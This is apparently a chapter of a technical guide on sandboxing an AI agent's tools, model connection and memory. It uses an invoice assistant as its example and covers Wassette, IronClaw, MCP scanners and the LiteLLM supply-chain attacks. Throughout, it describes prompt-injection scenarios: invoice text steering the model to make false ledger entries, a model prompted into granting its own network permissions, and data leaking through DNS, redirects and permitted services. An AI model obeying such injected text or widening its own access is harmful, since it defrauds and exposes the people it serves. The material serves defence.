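Astrid's gate copies the manifest when a capsule loads and bases its decisions on that copy. If an operator narrows the permissions in the file on disk, the change has no effect until the capsule reloads, and the code in version 0.8.0 that would watch for changes is not yet in use. Similarly, if the core checks permission only when a connection opens, the connection keeps working after the permission is revoked, much as Tock's capsules could keep using memory that an application had taken back. The safest procedure is to stop the module,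 close everything the core opened for it and restart it with the reduced permissions.

If the mail reader has ever held the mailbox password, withdrawing its network permission does not make the password secret again, so the firm also has to change it at the mail provider. The core can avoid this by opening the connection and logging in itself, so that the mail reader never holds the password.

Standing approvals should also expire. The core can record when each module last used each permission and propose removing any that have gone unused for 90 days, including those left over from old features. An update that requests fewer permissions can take effect at once, but one that requests more should wait for a person to approve it. The approval screen should show only the lines added to the manifest, because people who have to reread the whole manifest at every update will soon approve it without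 reading it.

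## Isolating tools

A permission gate restricts only code that has to go through it. An agent's tool list usually includes several kinds of tools, some of which never go through the gate. The builder therefore has to find out what each tool is and where it runs before deciding what it may do.

### Four things called tools

A compiled module, such as an invoice parser built as WebAssembly, is a program that the core loads into a sandbox. An MCP server is a separate program that runs on the user's machine or on someone else's. The model can also write code during a task and have the core run it. A skill is mostly written instructions for reaching a goal with the tools the model already has.

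| Tool | What a sandbox can confine | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled module | All of its code | False results, and harmful requests that its permissions allow |
| MCP server on the same machine | The whole process, if the core starts it in a sandbox | False results, and harmful requests that its permissions allow |
| MCP server on another machine | Nothing | Misuse of whatever the agent sends to it |
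| Code written by the model | All of the code | Permitted requests that injected text led the model to write |
| Skill | Any programs that come with it | The influence of its text on the model |

Skills are the hardest to review. As Pirch and colleagues explain, the model chooses at run time which tools to call, so one skill can lead to different calls with another model or another task. Nobody can derive a reliable list of permissions from a skill's text, but the builder can restrict which tools the model may call while it follows the skill. A skill for entering invoices might need the parser and the ledger writer. If neither module has the right to delete ledger entries, no wording in the skill can make the model delete one. Any program that comes with a skill needs its own manifest and sandbox, like any other module.

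Code that the model writes can often run with very few permissions. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) describes ToolPro, which lets a model submit a whole program instead of one tool call at a time. The program runs in a WebAssembly sandbox and cannot open files or network connections itself. It can only reach outside the sandbox through a function that calls one of the service's listed operations. The runtime checks each call's "read" or "write" label against the operation's own declaration.

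If the program fails partway, ToolPro repairs it and runs it again, but reuses the recorded results of finished writes instead of repeating them. A program that crashes at the seventeenth of 30 invoices would not enter the first 16 twice. The log records a write only after its result comes back, so a failure just before then could leave it unclear whether one invoice was entered. The gate also has to check each of the 30 entries separately, because someone who approves the program hasn't seen the values it will send.

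### Wassette

Microsoft's Wassette runs WebAssembly tools behind the ordinary MCP interface, so an agent that supports MCP can use sandboxed tools without any changes. Wassette downloads a tool from a registry, reads the types of its functions, turns them into tool descriptions for the model and runs the code in Wasmtime. Each tool starts without access to files, the network or environment variables, and a policy file for each tool lists the exceptions. In Microsoft's demonstration, a tool for fetching web pages could not open a blog post until the user granted it access to the blog's domain.

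Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* shows several limitations. A network rule specifies a host but no path or method. A tool receives its API key through an environment variable, so it can send the key to any host it is allowed to contact. Memory limits were still a planned feature in January 2026. The guide directs operators to the debug log for denied requests, so an operator who keeps only ordinary logs may miss a tool's attempts to exceed its permissions.

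Microsoft recommends granting permissions by asking the agent, which then calls a built-in tool such as `grant-network-permission`. This gives the model access to the permission control, as in OpenClaude. Injected text could lead the model to request the same grant, and the main obstacle would be the client's confirmation prompt to the user. A client that approves tool calls automatically would remove that obstacle. Microsoft's announcement also suggests telling an agent that gets stuck to "please fix the permission errors", which encourages the model to widen permissions until the errors stop. It is safer to grant permissions from the command line and disable the grant tools in the client.

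### Credentials that the tool never holds

IronClaw, a personal assistant modelled on OpenClaw and written in Rust, goes further than Wassette in handling credentials. Its *WASM Tool Sandbox Interface*, from the early version 0.4.0, lists every function the core provides to WebAssembly tools. These functions let a tool write to the log, read the clock, read a workspace file, make a web request, call another tool and check whether a secret exists, but none returns the secret's value.

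In IronClaw 0.24.0, each tool comes with a file that lists the addresses it needs and the names of its credentials. *HTTP endpoint allowlist validation* contains the code for the first step below, and the project's README gives the order of the remaining steps.

1. The core parses the address and, by default, refuses anything except an encrypted connection to a listed host, with the path and method that the entry allows. It also refuses an address with a user name in front of the host, because the check and the web client might disagree about which part is the host.
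2. It searches the request for secrets.
3. It adds the credential.
4. It sends the request, then searches the response for secrets before the tool sees it.

The last search is useful because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages, including the key.

Suppose the firm's ledger is an online accounting service. The ledger writer sends a request to add an entry, and the core adds the key to the outgoing request. An attacker who takes over the ledger writer can make false entries while the module is running, but cannot copy the key and continue from another machine after the firm stops the module. The firm should still get a key that can only add entries, because the core will attach it to every request the manifest permits.

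The searches for secrets are a weaker protection because they match known patterns. They can catch a key in plain text, but they miss an encrypted key, which looks like any other data, and a stolen invoice, which doesn't match a pattern for keys.

IronClaw's README claims that "all untrusted tools run in isolated WebAssembly containers" and that tools never see secrets. The project's more detailed documents support this for only one of the three ways IronClaw runs outside code. The table draws on IronClaw's *Tool System* and its network security reference (IronClaw, 2026).

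| | WebAssembly tool | Job in a Docker container | MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement | WebAssembly sandbox | Container with reduced rights | None |
| Credentials | The core adds them | For encrypted traffic, the job fetches the decrypted credential | The server manages its own |
| Network rule | Host, path and method | Host | None that IronClaw can enforce |

For container jobs, IronClaw's proxy forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it, so it cannot insert a key. IronClaw gives each job a token that works only for that job, and withdraws the job's access to credentials when the container closes. But a job can keep a copy of any key it has already fetched.

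IronClaw can also build a new WebAssembly tool from a user's description. The sandbox applies to these tools too, but if the model writes the permission file along with the code, a person has to approve that file.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

The most common gap in these designs is a tool that runs outside the sandbox. In their tool guide, IronClaw's developers describe an MCP server as an external process with full system access and concede that IronClaw cannot prevent it from leaking data. Pirch and colleagues, who found in tests that several protections failed across the four agents they studied, also note that IronClaw sandboxes tools only when it calls them directly.

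The guide recommends MCP wherever a good server already exists, and WebAssembly for tools that handle sensitive credentials, such as email or banking tools. This is a reasonable way to choose which tools to rebuild first, but it doesn't make the other servers safe, because an unsandboxed calendar server can read the same files as an unsandboxed banking server.

Both kinds of tool also look identical to the model. If the firm replaces its sandboxed parser with a popular MCP server that does the same job, the assistant's conversations look the same as before, but the new parser can read any file the user can, possibly including one with the mailbox password, and can connect to any address. The core doesn't check where the tool runs. It should record the sandbox type that a person approved for each tool and treat a weaker sandbox as a wider permission.

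Astrid has the same gap with capsules that run as native processes and with programs that capsules start on the host. Its gate intercepts only host-function calls, but a native process can call the operating system directly. Only the operating system can restrict such a process, for example with a system-call filter or a container.

A builder can keep existing MCP servers by having the core start them in gVisor or a container, with access to only the folders they need and a filtered network connection. An auditor can find tools running outside these sandboxes by comparing all the processes that the agent's account has started with the core's list of sandboxes. On Linux, each process's status file shows whether the process has a system-call filter.

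The programs that manage a sandbox run outside it and need their own checks. In one OpenClaw vulnerability that GitLab lists, OpenClaw could start a control server for the sandboxed browser without requiring authentication. Another let configuration values add dangerous Docker options, such as access to host folders. The remedies are to authenticate every control request and accept only a fixed list of container options.

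### Files opened outside the sandbox

A sandboxed program can also cause harm by giving a file to a program with more rights. Flatpak, a system for sandboxing Linux desktop applications, lets an application ask the desktop to open a file or link in another program. The desktop usually does this without asking the user, because a prompt at every click would be too disruptive.

GNOME's *Flatpak Sandbox Escape via Yelp* (2026) describes how a sandboxed application could escape through Yelp, the GNOME desktop's help viewer, which ran outside any sandbox. A malicious application could have Yelp open a crafted help file, which could then send the user's files to a web server. Codean Labs found the problem during a security audit, and Yelp 49.1 fixed it. GNOME does not consider it a bug in Flatpak, because Flatpak worked as designed. The sandbox's security also depends on every unsandboxed program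 that can open a file from a sandboxed one.

Similarly, the invoice assistant's parser opens each attachment in a tightly confined process, but the bookkeeper may then check the amount by opening the original PDF in an ordinary viewer, which runs with all of the bookkeeper's rights. A sandboxed module could instead turn each page into a plain image, and the approval screen could show only that. If the firm needs the original, it can open it in a viewer without network access. The core should log every file that leaves a sandbox and the program that receives it, so that if the program later connects to an unknown host, the connection can be traced to its cause.

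### Controlling outbound network traffic

Most useful tools need some network access, and a list of permitted hosts is the usual way to limit it. Data can still leave through name resolution, redirects and the permitted services themselves.

Before a program can connect to a name such as `api.example.com`, it has to look up the numerical address. The request goes to a server that the domain's owner controls, so a module that can look up any name can send out stolen data by putting it in the name, without opening a connection. The core should therefore do all lookups, and only for names that have passed the check.

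A name lookup can also return an address inside the firm's own network, which is the danger Astrid's second check addresses. Comments in entelix's *dns.rs* describe the same gap in an ordinary web client, which looks up the name only after the host check has passed. OpenClaw's *Network proxy* recommends checking the destination after the lookup and immediately before connecting. The check must also recognise every way of writing an address. GitLab records a case where OpenClaw blocked local addresses but missed a longer notation for them.

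A permitted server can answer a request with a redirect to another address, which many clients follow automatically. IronClaw's built-in web tool returns an error for any redirect and checks every address a hostname resolves to. IronClaw's network reference lists these protections for the built-in tool but not for requests from WebAssembly tools, so an auditor should test whether they apply to those requests too.

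Credentials can also reach the wrong host. When a server refused a download, OpenClaw's optional Microsoft Teams extension could retry with its access token attached. According to GitLab, the default list of permitted hosts matched only the end of a host name and included domains that many customers share. A token could therefore go to a host that should not have received it. The core should tie each credential to exact host names and log every host that receives it.

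Permitted services are harder to control because the traffic looks legitimate. NemoClaw, an NVIDIA wrapper that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, blocks unlisted hosts and asks the operator about them, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. But NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) shows that the default list includes GitHub, the npm package registry and Telegram. Anyone can open an account on these services, and a rule that checks only the host allows traffic to an attacker's account as well as the firm's. Microsoft's reference list of common domains for Wassette includes entries such as `*.amazonaws.com`, under which anyone can rent storage, although Microsoft advises granting only what a tool needs.

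Path rules help when the account name is part of the path. The core should also remove any credentials that a module adds to a request, because the module could otherwise use an attacker's key to upload data to the attacker's account.

For a simple service, the core can build the whole request. Suppose a module needs exchange rates and may choose only one of 30 currency codes, while the core fills in the rest of the address. Each request then carries less than 5 bits chosen by the module, apart from what its timing might reveal. Leaking a 300-byte invoice record would take about 490 requests, or more than three months at a limit of five a day.

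### What a filtering proxy must check

A proxy makes connections on behalf of other programs and can apply one set of rules to all of them. It works as a security boundary only if those programs have no other way to connect. According to Docker's *Policies*, a proxy on the host is the only way out of Docker's agent sandboxes. OpenClaw's arrangement is looser because the operator has to supply the proxy and OpenClaw routes only its normal web clients through it. IronClaw points its containers to a proxy with environment variables, which a program can ignore. An auditor should run a program that ignores these variables and confirm that it cannot connect.

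The following checks come from the failures above and the rules in Bashkit, a small sandboxed shell whose network filter requires the host, port and protocol to match exactly.

| Check | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Host, port and protocol match an entry | A module reaches another service on a permitted machine, or sends data unencrypted |
| The proxy and the web client parse the address in the same way | The proxy approves one host and the client contacts another |
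| Every address behind the name is acceptable, in any notation | A module reaches the firm's internal machines |
| The proxy connects to the address it checked | The name leads somewhere else a moment later |
| Each redirect passes all the checks again | A permitted server sends the client to a forbidden one |
| Path, method and size fit the module's job | A module uploads files to a site it may only read |

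A proxy can't read the path or method of an encrypted request unless it decrypts the traffic, which would give it access to everyone's data. A host function for web requests avoids this because the core receives the request before it is encrypted. The web client then becomes part of the trusted core, or of a separate module that the core has to trust with the traffic. In the invoice assistant, the host function is worth adding for the ledger service and the exchange rates. Mail uses a different protocol, so the core can instead open a connection to one fixed mail server.

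Pirch and colleagues also recommend applying the same rules to every channel, including email, messaging and shell commands. Otherwise, a module blocked from one channel can use another. The core should log the number of requests and bytes per module and destination, because a module that normally sends 2 KB a day and suddenly sends 5 MB needs investigation even if every request was permitted.

### Installing and updating modules

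A module's signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file, not that the code is harmless. An attacker who steals the key can sign anything. Signatures are still useful for updates, because the core can refuse a new version from a different publisher.

According to Microsoft's announcement, publishers can sign WebAssembly tools with existing software, and Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* describes distribution with signature verification. A tool's permission list needs the same protection, but *Permission System Design* (Mossaka, 2025) listed signatures and checksums for Wassette's policy files as future work. Wassette could already load those files from a web address, so an operator could have verified a tool and still accepted altered permissions.

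Hash pinning is stricter because the core records the hash of the exact file a person approved and refuses to run anything else. Microsoft's demonstration loads its tools under the label `latest`, which refers to the publisher's most recent upload. That is convenient for a demonstration, but the firm should record the hash behind the label and change it only through an approved update.

The installer also handles untrusted data before any sandbox is running. GitLab lists OpenClaw flaws in which a plugin's name, or a folder named in a skill's description, could make the installer write outside the intended directory. The unpacking code also lacked firm limits, so a small archive could expand until it exhausted the machine's resources. The core should choose the folder name itself and unpack each archive in a sandbox with limits on size and time. It should stop the installation if any file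 appears outside the module's folder.

When a tool's manifest changes, the core should check whether the old permissions cover each permission in the new one, and ask a person to approve any that they don't. Comparing the text of the two manifests can miss a wider permission, because changing `api.example.com` to `*.example.com` alters only a few characters. The core should also ask for approval if the sandbox is weaker, the publisher is new or the tool's description has changed, since the model chooses tools by their descriptions.

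When an MCP server runs on another machine, the core has no file to pin. It can instead record a hash of the server's tool list, including descriptions and argument formats, and disable the server if the hash changes. This detects an added tool, such as one that deletes data, but not a change in what an existing tool does with the data it receives.

An approved change must also take effect. OpenClaw used a hash of its settings to decide whether to replace a running container, but it sorted some lists before hashing them. Reordering those lists therefore left the hash unchanged, and the old container could stay in use. As with a revoked permission, the core should restart the module in a new sandbox after every change. A sandbox older than its settings file is a sign of this fault.

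Module updates are usually less urgent than patches to the sandbox engine. The firm can hold an ordinary parser update for a week in case other users find a problem first, but it shouldn't delay fixes for known security flaws in the parser.

### Malicious skills

According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills in February 2026. They counted more than a million skills on marketplaces a few months later. These figures show that people publish malicious skills, but not how common such skills are, since VirusTotal may have examined only part of the supply.

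Pirch and colleagues also describe how a skill can replace a trusted tool. It might overwrite a helper script, or change the list of folders where the system looks for programs, so that the agent starts a different program under a familiar name. OpenClaw had a flaw that sometimes made it accept such a list from an untrusted source. The core should identify each program by its full path and hash, and prevent skills from changing the tool register. Logging the hash of every program started would reveal a substitution.

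### SandScope and its survey of MCP servers

Servers that aren't malicious can also reveal too much. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe SandScope, a scanner they built to look for such leaks. They are mainly concerned with confused deputies, such as a file tool that returns an API token because instructions on a web page led the model to request it.

SandScope plants unique made-up values, called canaries, in environment variables, files and tool arguments. It then starts the server, either in a WebAssembly sandbox or as an ordinary process, and requests its list of tools. In a deeper scan, it also calls tools whose names suggest reading or listing, and skips any that seem to delete, write or run things. It then searches for the canaries, and some simple encodings of them, in the text that the model would receive. A match shows that data from a known source reached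 the model, but finding no match proves little, because SandScope cannot recognise a canary that a tool has encrypted, compressed or summarised.

Tan and colleagues first tested SandScope on 30 small programs with known behaviour. It found 16 of the 18 problems and raised no false alarms. The two programs it missed imitated malware that contacts its controller, but their output contained nothing SandScope searches for.

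They then took the 100 most-starred MCP repositories on GitHub, after removing items such as development kits and curated lists.

| Stage | Repositories |
|---|---|
| In the collection | 100 |
| Ready for an attempt to run them | 91 |
| Completed a basic scan | 35 |
| Completed a deeper scan with more tool calls | 33 |
| Sent at least one canary to the model | 12 |

Most of the losses had ordinary causes. Of the 56 repositories that failed the basic scan, 19 did not build, 31 did not start properly and 6 failed or timed out during a call.

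Not all 12 repositories contain a vulnerable server. In one, a tool returned a canary from an environment variable, so a real key stored there would have reached the model. In another, the server only repeated an invalid argument in its reply, which is harmless by itself. The sample favours popular servers that start without special accounts or configuration, so the share of 12 in 33 may not hold for other servers.

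SandScope also collected descriptions of 1,127 tools from 71 repositories, including some that it could not run. It classified 886 of the tools as offering at least one sensitive ability, such as network access (500 tools), file access (204) or starting programs (62). These figures count the abilities available in the tools, many of which need them to do their jobs.

Comparing descriptions with behaviour is more useful to someone writing manifests. In 4 of the 33 repositories, SandScope detected signs of network activity although no tool's description suggested any. One was a desktop configuration tool that tried to contact an outside host for browser support. The attempt may have been innocent, but a manifest that granted no network access would have blocked it and logged it for a reviewer to follow up.

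SandScope does not confine a server that it runs as an ordinary process, and Tan and colleagues advise adding a container or similar sandbox. Half of the basic scans took 3.2 seconds or less, so the firm could scan each update to an MCP server before approving it, in a container that holds canaries and no real credentials.

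## Isolating the model

"Sandboxing the model" can mean protecting against three different problems. A model on the firm's own machine consists of data files and a server program, and both can have ordinary software flaws. The library that connects an agent to a hosted model can also have flaws, and it holds a key and handles every prompt. Either kind of model may reply with a harmful tool call. A sandbox limits the damage from flawed files, servers and libraries, but not from a harmful tool call.

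### Model files that can run code

A trained model is mostly numbers, called weights, stored in arrays called tensors. Loading a model should only require copying these numbers into memory. But PyTorch, the main framework for building models, has traditionally saved them with pickle, Python's general method of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can include calls to Python functions. An attacker can add a call that runs as soon as someone loads the model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which the added code deletes the developer's files. It also lists other formats with the same weakness, including joblib, dill and HDF5.

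Safetensors, a file format that the model-sharing site Hugging Face introduced in 2022, stores only tensors. The file starts with a header that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is the tensors' numbers. The loader checks the header and copies the numbers. The loader could still have a memory bug, but the format has no instruction for calling a function.

Pickle remains common. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models on Hugging Face were still increasing. Repositories that offer a model in both pickle and safetensors had 1.70 billion downloads a month, and many keep the pickle copy only for older software. Choosing a repository that contains a safetensors file is therefore not enough, and an operator also has to set the loader to accept only that file.

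PyTorch also has a restricted loader, `weights_only`, meant to accept only the kinds of object a model needs. In 2025, a flaw in it (CVE-2025-32434) let a file run code anyway, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Like vm2, a restricted loader has to anticipate every route to a dangerous function.

A safe weight format also doesn't protect the operator if the model comes with its own Python code. Some repositories include code that defines the model's structure, and the Transformers library runs it if the operator sets `trust_remote_code`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites a scan that found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. It also cites ways to evade scanners, such as delaying the harmful code or having it check the machine first. An operator who needs such a model should review its code and pin the version, as for any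 other module.

If a model exists only as a pickle file, the operator can load it once in a sandbox without network access or credentials, save the tensors as safetensors and record the hash of the new file. This removes any executable code in the pickle file but not any harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

### Flaws in inference servers

An inference server loads a model's weights and answers requests from other programs. Two 2025 vulnerabilities in vLLM, a widely used open-source server, came from how it loaded data while running.

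| Flaw | Missing check | Fixed in | Repair to apply in any core |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32444 | An optional component accepted pickle data from any machine that could reach its network port | 0.8.5 | Use a data-only format between servers, and close the port to outsiders |
| CVE-2025-62164 | The server did not properly validate tensors that a client sent in place of a text prompt | 0.11.1 | Accept only text from modules, or check every position in a tensor before using it |

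The second flaw could crash the server and possibly let a client run code on it. It depended on a change in PyTorch 2.8.0 that switched off some integrity checks by default. A library update can therefore remove a check that the server relies on, even if the server's own code hasn't changed.

A local inference server should run as a separate module with read-only weights and no credentials. It should connect only to the core, to receive prompts and return replies. An attacker who takes over the server can still read those prompts and falsify replies, but has no direct way to send the prompts elsewhere. If the server uses a graphics processor, it also needs access to the processor's driver, which usually adds a lot of privileged code that an attacker could target. The core should log every restart, since a server that crashes repeatedly on one client's requests may be under attack.

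### A connection module with one address and no files

The invoice assistant uses a hosted model, so the provider is responsible for the weights and the inference server. The firm has to protect the model connection, which could have this manifest:

```toml
[package]
name = "model-connection"
version = "2.1.0"

[[component]]
file = "model-connection"
hash = "HASH-OF-MODEL-CONNECTION"

[subscribe]
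"model.request" = { handler = "complete" }

[publish]
"model.reply" = {}

[capabilities]
net = ["api.provider.example"]
fs_read = []
fs_write = []
host_process = []
```

The manifest doesn't contain the provider's key, because the core adds it to each outgoing request, as it does with the ledger key. If the provider's library has to encrypt its own traffic, the module must hold the key. The firm should then use a separate key for this assistant, with a spending limit.

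A malicious module can still leak data even if the only address it can reach is the model provider's. Some providers offer tools that fetch web pages from their own servers, and the module could use them to send invoice data to an attacker by putting it in the web address to be fetched. The firm should turn these tools off in its provider account, or the core should block requests that use them.

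### The LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is an open-source package that connects programs to more than 100 model providers through one interface. Developers can use it as a library or run it as a gateway, a server that holds the provider keys and forwards other programs' requests. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

LiteLLM confirmed the March attack in its *Security Update* (2026). The company believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner used in its release process. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) also attributes the theft of the publishing token to Trivy. The malicious code searched files and environment variables for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, then sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain the company does not own.

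Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that one of the two malicious LiteLLM versions could run its code without being imported. Installing it was enough, because it included a file that Python runs every time it starts. Agent frameworks and MCP servers that depended on LiteLLM without pinning a version could install it without their users choosing it.

The October attack began with a mistake in May, when the company behind LiteLLM published the master key to an internal tool for running agents. The company removed the file but never revoked the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). An attacker used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of the project's repositories.

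| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How they reached PyPI, Python's package registry | The attacker uploaded them directly | LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published the package |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official Docker image | Unaffected, because its dependencies were pinned | Malicious under several labels, including `latest` and `main-stable` |

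After March, the company isolated parts of its release process and began signing its Docker images. But LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline signed the October release, so the release would have passed a signature check. Pinning a hash would have kept existing installations on the old version. Waiting a day before installing updates would have avoided both attacks, although this approach depends on someone else discovering the problem first.

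Martin reports about 49,000 downloads of the October package. The attacker was using stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could access within about four and a half hours of the upload. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) adds that the malware searched the gateway's database for provider keys.

If the invoice assistant's model connection had included either version, the malicious code would have found no mailbox password, ledger key or provider key under the manifest above. Its attempt to contact `models.litellm.cloud` would have failed, and the core would have logged it. The code could still have read each prompt and changed each reply, for example to request a false ledger entry.

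This protection requires each module to have its own Python environment, because a file that runs whenever Python starts would run in every module that shares the environment. The firm should also build modules in a sandbox that holds no keys. If a developer builds the module by installing the package on an ordinary laptop, the malware can take the laptop's credentials before the assistant's sandbox exists.

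### What a gateway concentrates

A gateway can also be vulnerable without any malicious release. The Hacker News (2026) describes three linked flaws that let an ordinary user of a LiteLLM gateway become its administrator and run code on the server. One was a missing authorisation check. Version 1.83.14-stable fixed all three.

*Breaking LiteLLM*, by the Obsidian Security researchers who found the flaws, lists what an attacker could then take. The gateway encrypted the provider keys in its database, but the secret for decrypting them was on the same server. This kind of encryption protects the keys if someone steals a copy of the database, but not if they compromise the server.

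Keys can also leak through logs. In March, LiteLLM found that one type of custom safety filter could cause full request headers, including keys, to appear in its spending logs and monitoring data. If the core logs the request before adding the key, that log cannot contain the key.

A gateway is useful to a company with many programs and providers. The invoice assistant has one provider, so a small module written directly against that provider's interface would be easier to review. LiteLLM itself calls Mistral directly, using ordinary web requests instead of Mistral's Python package, so it was unaffected when attackers published a malicious version of that package in May 2026.

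### The model's reply as an untrusted request

An instruction hidden in an invoice can turn the ledger writer into a confused deputy even if the inference server has no flaws and nobody has tampered with the connection. The model's request for a false entry leaves the server as a normal reply, so a stronger sandbox around the server would not stop it.

The protection has to be where the request takes effect. *Proposal: Language Models and the Agent Runtime*, from capOS, a capability-based operating system project, describes how this could work. capOS's developers have not built this design, so there is no evidence yet of how it performs. In the design, a tool call is only a suggestion. The model's process holds no rights to tools, files or the user's session, and a separate program, the runner, decides what to do with each call. For the invoice assistant, the steps would be as follows.

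1. The model requests `ledger.add` with a supplier, an invoice number, an amount and a bank account.
2. The core checks that the planner offered this tool to the model for the current task. If not, it returns an error.
3. It checks the arguments against the tool's declared format. An amount of "1.840,00" fails if the format requires a plain number.
4. It looks up whether this call may run, needs a person's approval or is forbidden.
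5. It runs the call with a time limit, logs it and returns the result to the planner.

The runner never treats ordinary text as a command. If an invoice contains a dangerous shell command and the model repeats it in an answer, the runner does not execute it. This removes one source of accidents, but injected text can still lead the model to make a correctly formatted tool call. capOS does not claim strong defences against manipulation of the model itself.

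Rights should therefore belong to a particular call in a particular task. Suppose the bookkeeper asks how much the firm paid a supplier last year, and the assistant answers using the same model it uses for new invoices. If the model had a general right to add ledger entries, text in an old invoice could make it add one while answering. If the right belongs only to the task of entering one new invoice, the core refuses that request, no matter which model made it or how convincing its explanation is.

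capOS assigns an approval mode to each tool, and by default asks the user before any change to local data. That would mean about 30 prompts a day for ledger entries alone. To ask only about new bank accounts, the invoice assistant's core has to look at the arguments as well as the tool.

The log entry needs enough detail to explain a bad tool call later. capOS would record the model's identity, the available tools, the exact arguments, the permission decision and the outcome. The runner writes this record because it has access to both the request and the execution, whereas the model's process has access only to the request. Refused calls should be logged too, since a sudden rise in refusals after a particular document arrives is a sign of prompt injection.

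### Shared models, separate instances and model capabilities

The planner uses a model to choose tools, the parser may need one for scanned invoices, and the supplier memory may need one to turn text into lists of numbers for searching.

| Design | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Simple, with only one connection to review | A fault can mix one module's data into another's request |
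| One instance per module | A compromised instance sees only one module's prompts | More processes, memory and keys to manage |
| A model offered as a capability | The core decides which module may use which model, and how much | The module may not know where its data goes |

The main danger in sharing a model is sharing conversations, since the weights don't change when the model answers a request. capOS avoids this by keeping no conversation in the model's process, so each request has to contain everything the model needs. A compromised server could still store the requests it receives, which is a reason to run separate instances for more sensitive data. IsolateGPT, a research system, goes further and gives each application its own model.

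capOS's design lets separate instances of a local model share one copy of the weights. capOS estimates 0.7 to 2.0 GiB for a small model with one to three billion weights. Three instances would therefore need up to 2 GiB plus working memory for each, compared with up to 6 GiB for three independent copies.

Offering the model as a capability allows finer control. In capOS, a module with a handle to a language model can request replies but cannot read the weights, change the model's settings or choose another model. A separate type of handle only lets a module convert text for searching, which is all the supplier memory needs.

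However, capOS by design hides whether a handle leads to a local model or an outside provider, and lets a central policy service choose between them. This makes models easy to exchange but could send a module's data off the machine without the module's author expecting it. The core should record "local" or the provider's name as part of the permission and treat any change as a new permission.

One model connection that stores no conversations is enough for the invoice assistant. The planner would start a new conversation for each invoice, so one supplier's text cannot influence the handling of the next invoice through the conversation history. If the parser uses the model for scanned pages, its requests should offer no tools, and the core should discard any tool call in the reply.

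### Replacing one model with another

In Astrid and many gateways, an operator can switch models without changing the rest of the agent. The core's guarantees still hold afterwards, as long as the model itself has no rights, but the new model may behave completely differently.

| Property | After the switch | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Module permissions, checks on tool calls, logging | Unchanged | Confirm that the configuration has not changed |
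| The company that receives the prompts | May change | Approve it as a new permission |
| Reading invoices and choosing tools | May change | Repeat old invoices and compare the proposed entries |
| Response to injected text | May change | Repeat invoices that contain planted instructions |
| Cost and speed | May change | Compare them over the same set of invoices |

The firm can test a new model by giving it copies of incoming invoices but no connection to the ledger writer, then comparing its proposed entries with the ones the bookkeeper accepted. At 30 invoices a day, the firm gets 300 comparisons in ten working days. If none of the proposed entries is wrong, the true error rate could still be up to about 1%, or one false entry every three or four working days. The test can detect a clearly worse model, but it can't justify removing the bookkeeper's approval of payments.

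Planted instructions should include some that the gate would block and some that it would permit. The gate will stop forbidden calls, but a new model that requests more of them than the old one will probably also make more harmful requests within its permissions.

A permission should name an exact model version where the provider offers one. In February 2026, a LiteLLM rule that permitted `anthropic/*` wrongly blocked a new Anthropic model for about three hours because the gateway had not refreshed its list of names. The operators wanted the rule to admit the new model, but for an agent that writes to a ledger, blocking it was arguably safer. A local model can be identified by the hash of its weights. With a hosted model, the firm must trust the provider that the version has not changed, so it should regularly repeat a small set of tests.

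Changes to the software that connects the agent to the model also need testing. In July, two LiteLLM versions moved certain instructions to a different part of each request when Claude Code used Amazon's model service. The answers were still correct, but LiteLLM reports that daily costs for affected teams rose two- to threefold because the provider could no longer reuse earlier processing. A similar change could also affect security if it moved document text into the part of the request reserved for the developer's instructions.

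Gateways can switch models automatically when a provider fails. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that this works only for errors the gateway can detect, and that the gateway logs a valid reply with worse content as a success. The core should therefore permit automatic switching only to models that have passed the firm's tests, and only between invoices. Switching partway through an invoice can also break the task. In LiteLLM, follow-up requests failed after a switch because they contained encrypted data that only the original account could use.

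For the invoice assistant, waiting is usually better than switching. An Anthropic incident on 25 October 2026 affected five models at once but lasted only half an hour, and an invoice can wait that long in a queue.

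## Isolating memory

Starting a new conversation for each invoice protects the invoice assistant, but long-term memory weakens that protection because it is meant to carry information between tasks. A false statement in an invoice could enter the supplier memory in March and redirect a payment in June.

### Four kinds of memory

An agent keeps information in four places, which differ in how long they last and in who should be able to change them.

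| Place | Example | Who should write | Who should read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text sent to the model for this step | The planner | The planner, the model connection and the provider |
| Session history | Every step taken for one invoice | The core, which only appends | The planner during that session; an auditor later |
| Long-term memory | The account a supplier's bills usually go to | The supplier memory, after the core's checks | The planner, for the current user and task |
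| Instruction files | "Never enter an invoice without a number" | The operator | The planner |

Pirch and colleagues point out that context and session history, though temporary, can contain sensitive data, and a memory update can make any of it permanent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into facts, records of past tasks, and procedures that the agent wrote for itself. Procedures are the riskiest because the agent follows them step by step. The invoice assistant can do without them, but if an agent needs them, a person should approve each one, as with a new skill.

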